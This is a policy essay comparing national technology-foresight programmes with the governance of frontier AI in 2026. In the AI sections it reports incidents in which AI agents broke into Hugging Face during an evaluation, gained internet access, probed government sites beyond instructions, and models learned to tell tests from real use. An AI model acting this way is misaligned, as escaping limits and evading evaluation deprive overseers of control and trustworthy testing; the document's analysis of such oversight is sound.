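Similarities between the foresight results and the government's policies would not have shown that foresight influenced those policies either. The second round, the Research Bill and the innovation strategy overlapped considerably, and Havas and colleagues point out that the people who lead foresight exercises are often the same people who advise ministries. Suppose a professor recommends more research on sensors at a foresight panel in March and to a ministry in May. If the ministry then funds sensors, the panel may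 have helped her refine the idea or win support for it, but she might have given the ministry the same advice without it.

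## Under what conditions did foresight influence decisions?

The Irish government created a large research fund within a year of receiving its foresight reports, while the Hungarian and Swedish governments acted on few of the recommendations they received. The exercises' links to government are a likelier explanation for this difference than the accuracy of their forecasts, which nobody could check yet, but the evidence is thin. Cassingena Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*, found few formal evaluations of national exercises, and most had a narrow scope. Havas and colleagues had four evaluations to work with when they looked for patterns.

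### How evaluators judge foresight

Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan proposed three tests for a foresight exercise, which Meissner summarises in *Results and Impact of National Foresight-Studies*. Efficiency is how well the organisers ran the exercise, judged by whether they chose suitable people and methods, supported the panels and stayed in touch with decision-makers. Impact is what the exercise produced and what changed as a result. Appropriateness is whether the exercise was the right thing to do, given what might have happened without it.

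The British programme of 1994–95 shows how the tests of efficiency, impact and appropriateness differ. Its survey results arrived late, which counts against its efficiency. On impact, a weakness is that it had little effect on existing research budgets. An evaluator judging its appropriateness would have to ask whether the same money and unpaid time would have achieved more elsewhere, for instance in joint projects between companies and universities.

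The impact of foresight is easy to mismeasure. Organisers can count meetings, printed reports and website visits, but these counts measure only activity. In *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006), Georghiou and Keenan prefer to look for "behavioural additionality", meaning changes in how people and organisations act that would not have happened without the exercise. They add that foresight is only one of several influences on policy. Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of participants. The sponsors of the British round that began in 1999 first wanted an evaluation based on indicators, but Cassingena Harper reports that they chose a gentler approach because the unpaid volunteers might have found an indicator-based one intrusive.

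What counts as impact also depends on what an exercise is for. Havas and colleagues distinguish three functions:

- **Informing policy** means supplying findings that officials can use now or later. The Hungarian officials who copied passages from foresight reports into later strategies were using foresight in this way.
- **Advising on policy** means working out what the findings imply for a particular body, given its own strategy, and turning them into policy. In Vienna, the city linked a foresight exercise closely to a rethink of its own innovation policy, although it may not have planned this from the start.
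- **Facilitating policy** means building the networks and shared aims that make a policy easier to carry out. A British project on infectious diseases, published in 2006, brought together government experts on plant and animal disease. Their laboratories then developed a handheld device for diagnosing both in the field, according to Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*.

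Evaluators generally accept, on little hard evidence, that foresight informs policy, but they have barely studied its other two functions. An official can be well informed and still decide as before, so advising, one of those two, matters most for whether foresight changes decisions.

### What a comparison of 35 countries can show

Meissner sent a questionnaire to the leaders of the most recent national exercise in each of 38 countries, and 35 countries replied. He added interviews and published evaluations, then scored each exercise on eight criteria with equal weight:

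- use of the results in policy, and whether the exercise was a regular one
- the initiator's standing and motives
- involvement of stakeholders
- resources
- experience
- the mix of methods
- attention to society as well as technology
- the independence of the responsible institution

The highest possible total was 1.00.

He found that exercises were more effective if they produced policy recommendations (a correlation of 0.479) or research priorities (0.480). Taken alone, each accounts statistically for about 23 per cent of the variation in effectiveness. This is a moderate relationship, and it fits the idea that officials find it easier to act on a proposal than on a scenario.

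National governments were the main users of the foresight results. Companies made little use of them because national studies covered much more than any one company's interests. Companies valued the exercises mostly for making contacts and for the chance to influence the government's long-term innovation policy.

These correlations cannot show that recommendations caused the success. A government that already intends to act is more likely both to ask for recommendations and to follow them. Many of the answers came from people who had led the exercises and had reason to think well of them. If Meissner measured effectiveness with the same eight-part score, the correlations are also partly circular, because the score includes use of the results in policy.

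Yet policy use has very little weight in the score. It makes up half of one criterion, and the lowest mark is one out of five. An exercise with no influence on policy could therefore still score 0.95 out of 1 with full marks on everything else. This may be why Sweden scored 0.88, level with Ireland and Korea at the top of the list, although its 2002–04 round had little apparent effect on policy.

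Meissner also found a correlation of 0.687 between countries' foresight scores and their scores on an innovation index. He acknowledges that the conditions for success may already have existed in the countries that did well. A country with capable ministries and strong universities will probably run better foresight exercises and also innovate more, even if neither causes the other.

### Six candidate conditions

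The individual cases are more useful than the correlations, because they show what happened to the results. They suggest six conditions that might help foresight to influence decisions:

1. The client holds the decision, and does not merely hope to persuade whoever does.
2. The results arrive before the decision.
3. Somebody has reserved money or authority for follow-up.
4. The recommendations are specific enough to assign to a named body.
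5. The exercise is independent enough for its results to be credible.
6. The people who would have to act take part.

The table applies these conditions to the national exercises. Norway has two rows because its research council ran two kinds of project. The entries are rough judgements, and "unclear" means that the evaluations provide little evidence.

| Exercise | Client holds decision | In time | Money or authority | Assignable | Independent | Actors took part | Effect on decisions |
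|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1998–99 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Large new research fund |
| Norway, energy and aquaculture, 2003–05 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Direct contribution to research programmes |
| Britain, 1994–95 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Small new schemes, marginal change elsewhere |
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Ideas in later strategies, few recommendations carried out |
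| Norway, three general technologies, 2003–05 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Difficulty in using the results |
| Australia, 1994–96 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| Germany, 1998 survey | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No ministry priorities |
| Sweden, 2002–04 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Little |

Norway comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its research council ran five foresight projects with the same scenario method and support team, involving more than 380 people, and then reviewed them (Norges forskningsråd, 2006). The council had built the projects on energy and aquaculture into large research programmes, and their results contributed directly to those programmes. The projects on biotechnology, advanced materials, and information and communications technology were meant to inform national research strategies, which involved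 many more organisations. These projects also produced new ideas and attracted public attention, but the council found it harder to turn their results into decisions.

The difference may be partly due to the subjects, since aquaculture is an industry with fairly clear boundaries, whereas biotechnology affects medicine, farming and much else. The projects also did not divide neatly, because the council also intended the communications project to help develop a particular programme. But the projects had the same organisers and used the same method, so neither is likely to explain why two of them did better.

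A foresight exercise can easily lose its client, as happened in Australia. Meissner (2007), in *Foresight-Studien*, reports that the organisers consulted the intended users throughout but published their results just as the government changed. The new government did not support the report, and some members of government revealed their opposition only when it appeared. There was also no mechanism for carrying out the recommendations. The German survey of 1998 lost its client in much the same way.

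Foresight needed more than good timing to influence decisions. The British panels of 1994–95 met their deadline, but their client controlled too little of the research budget. Ireland combined good timing with a proposal that a single ministry could carry out. Meissner reports that the Irish panels produced about 100 recommendations and that the organisers took only two to the government. The organisers thought ministers could not act on 100, and that participants would be disappointed when most were not carried out. The British panels had published more than three times as many recommendations as the Irish panels.

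A legal duty to use the results is the most explicit way to reserve authority for follow-up, and Korea has had one since 2001. Cassingena Harper writes that a law made regular foresight compulsory and required the government to apply the results in its science policy. The government examined 200 technologies in the 2008 exercise and then kept 90 of them as national priorities. The law gave this list official standing but did not guarantee that it would redirect much money. A list that long could include much of what laboratories were already doing, and Korean research spending had been growing quickly for a decade.

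The other two conditions, independence and broad participation, were less closely tied to success. Perceived party bias damaged the Swedish report, but the Australian report failed despite being independent, and the Irish exercise succeeded even though several panel members stood to gain from what their panels recommended. Broad participation helped people in Australia and Britain make contacts and reach agreement, but it did not lead to large changes in policy. Both conditions probably make it easier for a willing client to act, but neither is enough without a willing client.

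The table gives the strongest evidence for three conditions: the client held the decision, the results arrived in time, and somebody could carry out the recommendations. Reserved money also mattered, although in Ireland the fund came after the recommendation. But these conditions tend to occur together, and eight cases are too few to show which matters most. They may also all result from a minister's existing wish to act. Such a minister will commission an exercise at the right moment, ask for practical proposals and find the money, so foresight may get the credit for a decision that would have been made anyway.

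### Strong support from a distance

Ministers' support helps foresight but can also damage it. Havas and colleagues report that a minister's personal involvement in British foresight after 2002 probably made civil servants spend more time on the results. But close involvement threatens the independence of the work, and people who dislike the minister may dismiss the findings as party politics. Officials may also reinterpret the findings to suit policies they have already chosen. Havas and colleagues conclude that political support should be both "strong" and "distant", and admit this is hard to achieve.

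The British programme launched in 2002 tried to give each project both strong support and distance from the department sponsoring it. (Havas and colleagues call this the second British round and Cassingena Harper calls it the third, so the date identifies it more reliably.) Each project dealt with one problem and needed a sponsoring minister from a relevant department. According to Meissner, the minister chaired a group of about fifteen senior people, including some who controlled departmental budgets. This gave the project strong support. The chief scientific adviser, David King, provided the distance by directing the work with staff outside the sponsoring department. Most of the money came from the science budget, so departments normally did not have to pay.

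The organisers looked for topics that required thinking at least ten years ahead, did not duplicate other work and could lead to specific actions. They also held a follow-up meeting a year after each report. The government could still reject the findings. In the foreword to Foresight's summary of the flood report, King said the findings were independent and not government policy, and thanked the sponsoring department for its help.

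### The flood project

The best test of this arrangement is the project on flooding and coastal defence, which ran from late 2002 to April 2004 and cost about £1 million. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) sponsored it. Serious floods in 2000 had alarmed the government, and Elliot Morley, the minister responsible for flood defence, was trying to get departments to agree on a strategy. Defra and the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had been modelling that risk since 2001.

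About 60 scientists spent the first four months defining the questions and the main causes of future flooding, then divided the work into four or five large studies. The team developed four scenarios, which differed in how society governed itself and what it valued, and used models to estimate the damage under each over the next 30 to 100 years. If policy stayed the same, annual losses could reach £27 billion by the 2080s in the worst scenario. A combination of measures could limit annual losses to about £2 billion. Further engineered defences would cost about £70 billion over 80 years, or less than £1 billion a year.

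Two evaluations examined what happened next. PREST, the Manchester institute, assessed five of the new projects in 2006, and Dunleavy and colleagues at the London School of Economics reviewed eight in 2008. Neither team was fully independent, since PREST had helped to design the 1994–95 programme and the Foresight programme commissioned the 2008 review. But the 2008 reviewers criticised several projects, interviewed 50 people and tried to confirm researchers' claims with the officials concerned.

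The project led to more follow-up work with government than any of the other seven, although some people said that Defra had at first tolerated it rather than supported it, and that the Environment Agency had lobbied to do the work itself. Other researchers had not noticed a problem. The team decided not to make formal recommendations because departments disliked being told what to do, and one interviewee thought it was probably good that Defra believed the ideas were its own.

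The project still seems to meet the condition that recommendations should be specific enough to assign. Foresight's *Action Plan* listed activities, each with an owner and a completion date, so officials had definite tasks even though the scientific report did not instruct the department to do them. The tasks included refining the estimates of flood risk and of the money the government would probably need.

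In March 2005 the government published its flood strategy for England, *Making Space for Water*. Officials told Dunleavy and colleagues that the strategy took up the foresight project's central idea of combining engineering with other measures, such as financial incentives, and its estimates of the investment the country would need. Many of these ideas had been around for years, and some of the same people worked on both documents. One official said that foresight had been "30 to 40 per cent significant" to the strategy. The figure is only an impression, but an official trying to flatter the programme would have claimed more. Meissner reports that the 2006 evaluation came to a similar view, that the main benefit was to bring scattered work together and give it a focus.

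The effect on spending is harder to establish. According to Havas and colleagues' summary of the 2006 evaluation, the Treasury said the project had made important contributions to its 2004 spending review, which maintained the high level of flood funding granted in 2002. The 2002 decision came before the project had any results, so foresight cannot explain all of the funding.

Dunleavy and colleagues describe a further increase of £200 million, agreed in 2005. Their summary gives the new total as £800 million a year, but a later passage in the same report gives it as £800 million over three years. The three-year figure is too low to cover the whole flood programme. Water Power Magazine's *Foresight to tackle future UK floods* reports that Morley put that programme at more than US$600 million a year when the project began, which was nearly £400 million at the exchange rate of the time. Meissner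 gives a rise from €420 million to €700 million a year. All these accounts describe a large increase. None of the people interviewed in 2008 thought that foresight alone had caused it, but most agreed that it had helped to persuade the Treasury, which wanted research to back up any request for more money.

Closeness to the Treasury may have led the team to obscure some of its findings. One person told the reviewers that the team had deliberately presented the spending implications confusingly to avoid alarming Treasury officials. If that is true, the project gained influence partly by making its findings less clear to everyone else.

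The flood project met nearly all the conditions in the table, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. It does help answer the objection that foresight only works when the client has already decided. Morley wanted a strategy, but at least some of the department's officials seem to have been reluctant to let outsiders examine their policies, and they later used the results heavily. One official said the department would eventually have done the work anyway, though less thoroughly. The project therefore probably gave the department a better strategy, sooner, and a stronger case for the money than it would otherwise have had.

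### Why other British projects had less effect

Other British projects after 2002 also had sponsoring ministers, but some of those projects had much less influence. Dunleavy and colleagues used interviews, surveys, press coverage and references on websites to sort the eight projects into four groups.

| Overall impact | Projects |
|---|---|
| Major in most sectors | Flooding; obesity |
| Major in some sectors, but inconsistent | Infectious diseases; brain science and addiction |
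| Moderate in some sectors | Cognitive systems; transport infrastructure; online trust and crime |
| Low or uncertain | Uses of the electromagnetic spectrum |

References on websites show that people noticed a report, not that they acted on it. For example, government websites often mentioned the project on brain science and addiction, but the reviewers found that it had few specific effects. The obesity report was also only a few months old, so its high position mostly reflects its early reception.

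Timing explains much of the pattern. The flooding and obesity projects each finished shortly before the government published a major strategy on the subject, and the infectious diseases project responded to recent crises. All three also clearly fell within a department's responsibilities, whereas the spectrum project fit less neatly. It influenced some calls for research proposals, but Havas and colleagues report that the trade ministry had many other sources of advice and that fewer researchers responded than expected. The project on online trust and crime contributed to a government strategy on protecting information, but a change of minister may have limited its influence.

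Companies' responses to the flood project depended on what they stood to gain. Insurers, who pay for much of the damage, took part in workshops and later worked with local flood groups on cheaper premiums for householders who protected their homes. Property developers, who influence how many homes are at risk of flooding, hardly took part.

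## Who decides how frontier AI is developed?

Executives at a handful of American and Chinese companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI. Governments can delay or block some of them, mainly decisions to release a model to the public, but no ministry controls AI the way Britain's environment department controlled flood policy. Anyone organising a foresight exercise on AI therefore has to find out who could act on the results and how quickly they make decisions.

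### Five decisions and the people who make them

A frontier-development decision is a choice about whether, when, how or under what safeguards to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. The table starts with buying computing power because that has to happen first. The timescales are rough estimates of how quickly a company can make or change each decision.

| Decision | Who decides | Timescale | Who can overrule or obstruct them |
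|---|---|---|---|
| Buying computing power | Executives and boards of AI companies and their cloud suppliers | Years | Investors, lenders, planning authorities, governments that restrict chip exports |
| Starting or continuing a training run | The developer's executives | Days to months | The developer's board; no US regulator has to approve the run |
| Using a model internally for research | The developer's executives and research managers | Days to weeks | The board; few outsiders know enough to object |
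| Releasing a model | The developer's executives, usually after an internal safety review | Weeks | The US government, the European Commission and Chinese regulators, each within limits |
| Choosing safeguards | Safety staff and executives | Hours to months | The board beforehand; regulators and courts mostly afterwards |

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides, and a committee of the board can review the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that such a process led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" that the company itself had set.

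Internal use is the hardest of these decisions for outsiders to follow, because a company can use a model for months before any customer sees it. It also matters more than it used to, since companies now use their best models to help build the next ones. If a new model speeds up research, the company has a strong reason to start using it as soon as training ends, long before any public release.

### Private and public money

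Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, based on figures Fortune reported in October. Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Tom's Hardware put their combined total for 2025 at about $410 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from these companies.

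Public budgets for AI research are far smaller than the $740 billion a year that the four companies invest. The US government spent roughly $3 billion a year on civilian AI research in the mid-2020s, according to its budget documents, about as much as the companies invest in a day and a half. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year through its research and digital programmes.

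The comparison exaggerates the gap. Research grants mostly pay people, while the companies' capital spending goes on buildings, chips and power supplies. Many of these serve ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. But even if only a tenth of the companies' spending were for frontier AI, it would still be more than fifteen times the American and European budgets combined.

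A research ministry trying to steer frontier AI with grants would therefore have much less influence than the British government had over academic science in the 1990s. Grants can still support work that companies neglect, such as independent safety research, but they are unlikely to change which models companies train.

Computing power is also the only item in the table with a time horizon similar to those of the old foresight programmes. The Next Web reported in October that large technology companies had signed data-centre leases of up to 30 years. An executive who signs a 30-year lease is betting on demand for computing in the 2050s, although the company can change what it trains there many times before then.

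### Safety frameworks and how far they bind

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of such a model until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

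OpenAI got close to that point in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also said it was rewriting the whole framework.

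A reader of the framework would have expected the pause. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and could change the rules as a model approached the limit. A serious security incident the month before had given it another reason to pause, so the framework itself may have had little effect.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can withdraw a commitment. The policy, first published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing training, alone if necessary, if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The usual argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a company can use the same argument to excuse dropping almost any commitment it finds inconvenient, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the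 company is sincere.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. Whether a company has made a written commitment is therefore a poor guide to what it will do, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause without one.

Laws have made the frameworks somewhat more binding. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change it, but they have to publish the new version and explain the change. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI reserves for its own approach. That approach sometimes goes further than the law and may define catastrophic risk differently.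 Regulators will probably look mainly at the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework depend more on the company's goodwill.

By the autumn, OpenAI wanted stricter rules for the training process. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft.

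OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal and points out a problem with it. Pachocki would base the limits partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower scores are better. He expects major new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

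But companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same article equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If one company's software splits the article into 1,250 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,500, the first model's error per token is 0.80 and the second's is 0.67. Only the second model has passed Pachocki's range, although neither is better than the other. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit. Measuring error per character would avoid this problem, and Pachocki did suggest using other measurements. But companies would have to agree on such details before a common limit could be meaningful.

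### Why companies paused training in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed a run once. No government ordered any of these pauses.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. In July, some of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI cited this incident and the evidence about Astra's abilities as its two reasons for slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

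The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the model got this access through a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

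The public learned of this pause several days after it began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. If OpenAI's dates are right, that disclosure cannot have caused the pause, though it may explain when OpenAI announced it. A foresight panel or a minister would have heard of the decision when the pause was nearly half over.

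On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse.

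Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay might have little effect on the technology, since smaller-scale research would continue. Lifland (2026) uses a model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

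Anthropic also took a first step towards limiting internal use of its models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now compares Amodei's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

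Amodei wants a much longer wait if everyone has to observe it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that he proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times the 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much less caution Anthropic will accept while its competitors are free to continue. It suggests that a recommendation to one company will achieve less than a rule covering all of them, even if that company agrees with the recommendation.

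OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents in which models had gone beyond their intended limits. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's attention to Astra's abilities were more precautionary, but both companies were reacting to models they had already built or were about to train, and neither cited a long-term forecast as a reason.

### What governments can stop

The US government has the most direct influence, because the leading companies are American. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until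 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis that October described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

These events showed that a government can reverse a release decision within days if it is willing to use a legal power designed for something else. But outside experts cannot easily give useful advice on a decision without knowing its criteria, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

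The administration has otherwise preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

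The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Unless it does, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but the accord itself imposes no penalty.

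The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU.

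These duties generally depend on a company putting its model on the European market. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe has to consider them during training, but a model that an American company uses only for its own research in California probably falls outside European law. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, but not to get permission first.

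Chinese rules have a similar gap. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research that the public cannot use. In October 2026 the commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. These controls affect who gets Chinese technology more than how Chinese companies develop it.

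Public authorities in the United States, Europe and China have the most power when a company wants to offer a model to customers and the least when it wants to use one in its own laboratory. Some company leaders now want to change this. Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI and rules on the overall pace of frontier development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards on the same day, along with limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Both companies would benefit from rules that also slowed their rivals, so the details need scrutiny, but this self-interest is not a reason to dismiss the proposals.

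The Trump administration seems unlikely to impose such limits soon. Condon reports that Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because of its lead over China. Lifland, by contrast, thinks the United States would probably need an agreement with China to make the risks very small, because doing so would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead.

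### British research in 1994 and frontier AI in 2026

In 1994 the British panels had about nine months to advise a government whose research budgets changed from year to year, while OpenAI began and ended its September pause in 11 days. The two systems also differ in ways other than speed.

| | British public research, 1994 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Taxpayers, through ministries, research councils and university funding councils | Technology companies, their investors and lenders, and customers |
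| Decision-maker | Ministers and officials for budgets; research councils and academic reviewers for most grants | Company executives and boards; governments for some releases |
| Speed | Annual budgets and grants that usually lasted several years | Days to months for training, internal use and release; years for data centres |
| Secrecy | Public budgets and grants, with some confidential advice to ministers | Confidential training plans and unreleased models; companies choose much of what they disclose |
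| Number of actors | Six grant-giving research councils, more than a dozen ministries and about a hundred universities | Five American developers that signed the accord, their chip and cloud suppliers, and a few Chinese developers |

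## Has existing AI foresight changed any decision?

Six recent AI foresight efforts are large or prominent enough to compare with the programmes of the 1990s. Governments and international organisations set up four of them, and private research groups run the other two. Officials read and cite this work, and one of the reports may have slightly influenced a Californian law. But when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training in 2026, they mostly cited what AI models had already done or could nearly do, rather than foresight findings.

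Policymakers can read and cite a report without it changing their decisions. Suppose a minister has drafted a law on AI testing, and then adds a quotation from an expert report to her speech introducing it. She would have introduced the same law without the report.

### What governments asked for

The best-known effort began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence on advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is its second full report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed. People nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, as did reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the companies that would have to act on the findings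 saw them early.

Most of the report reviews existing research, but it also looks ahead to 2030. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

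The report contains no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for China, India, Saudi Arabia and the European Union to nominate people to the same panel, but it also means that nobody is assigned a task. The British flood project of 2002–04 made no formal recommendations either, but it produced an action plan that assigned responsibilities and set completion dates.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report (2025) added shorter "Key Updates" because, according to its press release, the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Two came out in the autumn of 2025.

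The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, according to Minkara on the website of the UN's Washington information centre. Members serve for three years, and the panel must report annually. The United Nations published the panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. Its main warning, according to a United Nations press release (2026), is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

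The UN panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, so it is too early to expect much influence. Opposition from the United States, the government with the most direct power over frontier companies, is a bigger difficulty. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, calls its own work "foresight". Its Expert Group on AI Futures was meant to give governments the knowledge and tools for forward-looking policies, according to the *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023). The group helped prepare a survey on 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, which the OECD began in August 2023 (*Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary*, 2024). The OECD's *Assessing potential future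 artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024) narrowed the list to ten priority benefits and ten priority risks. These range from faster scientific progress to the concentration of power, and a minister could agree with all twenty without knowing which to act on first.

The OECD then turned to scenarios. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. OECD staff interviewed experts and used the organisation's own indicators of what AI can do.

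### The British scenarios

The British scenarios have the closest connection with the 1990s. The Government Office for Science succeeded the Office of Science and Technology and still has a Foresight team, which produced scenarios for AI in 2030. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the team built the first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts.

For its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the Government Office for Science began with five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes in pairs and threw out combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the team wrote up the five that they judged most varied and informative. The office also commissioned research on what members of the public thought of the scenarios.

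This procedure is more disciplined than the one most British panels followed in 1994, but the office did not publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025. By June 2026 it had replaced them. The new version adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Its five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task and companies neglect safety as they race each other.

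Officials are supposed to use the scenarios to test policies. For example, a plan to retrain office workers as software testers might work well in "Slow Burn" but fail in "Transformation Economy", where AI does most such work without people. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. They also come without probabilities, so a department has to decide for itself how much to spend preparing for "Take-Off".

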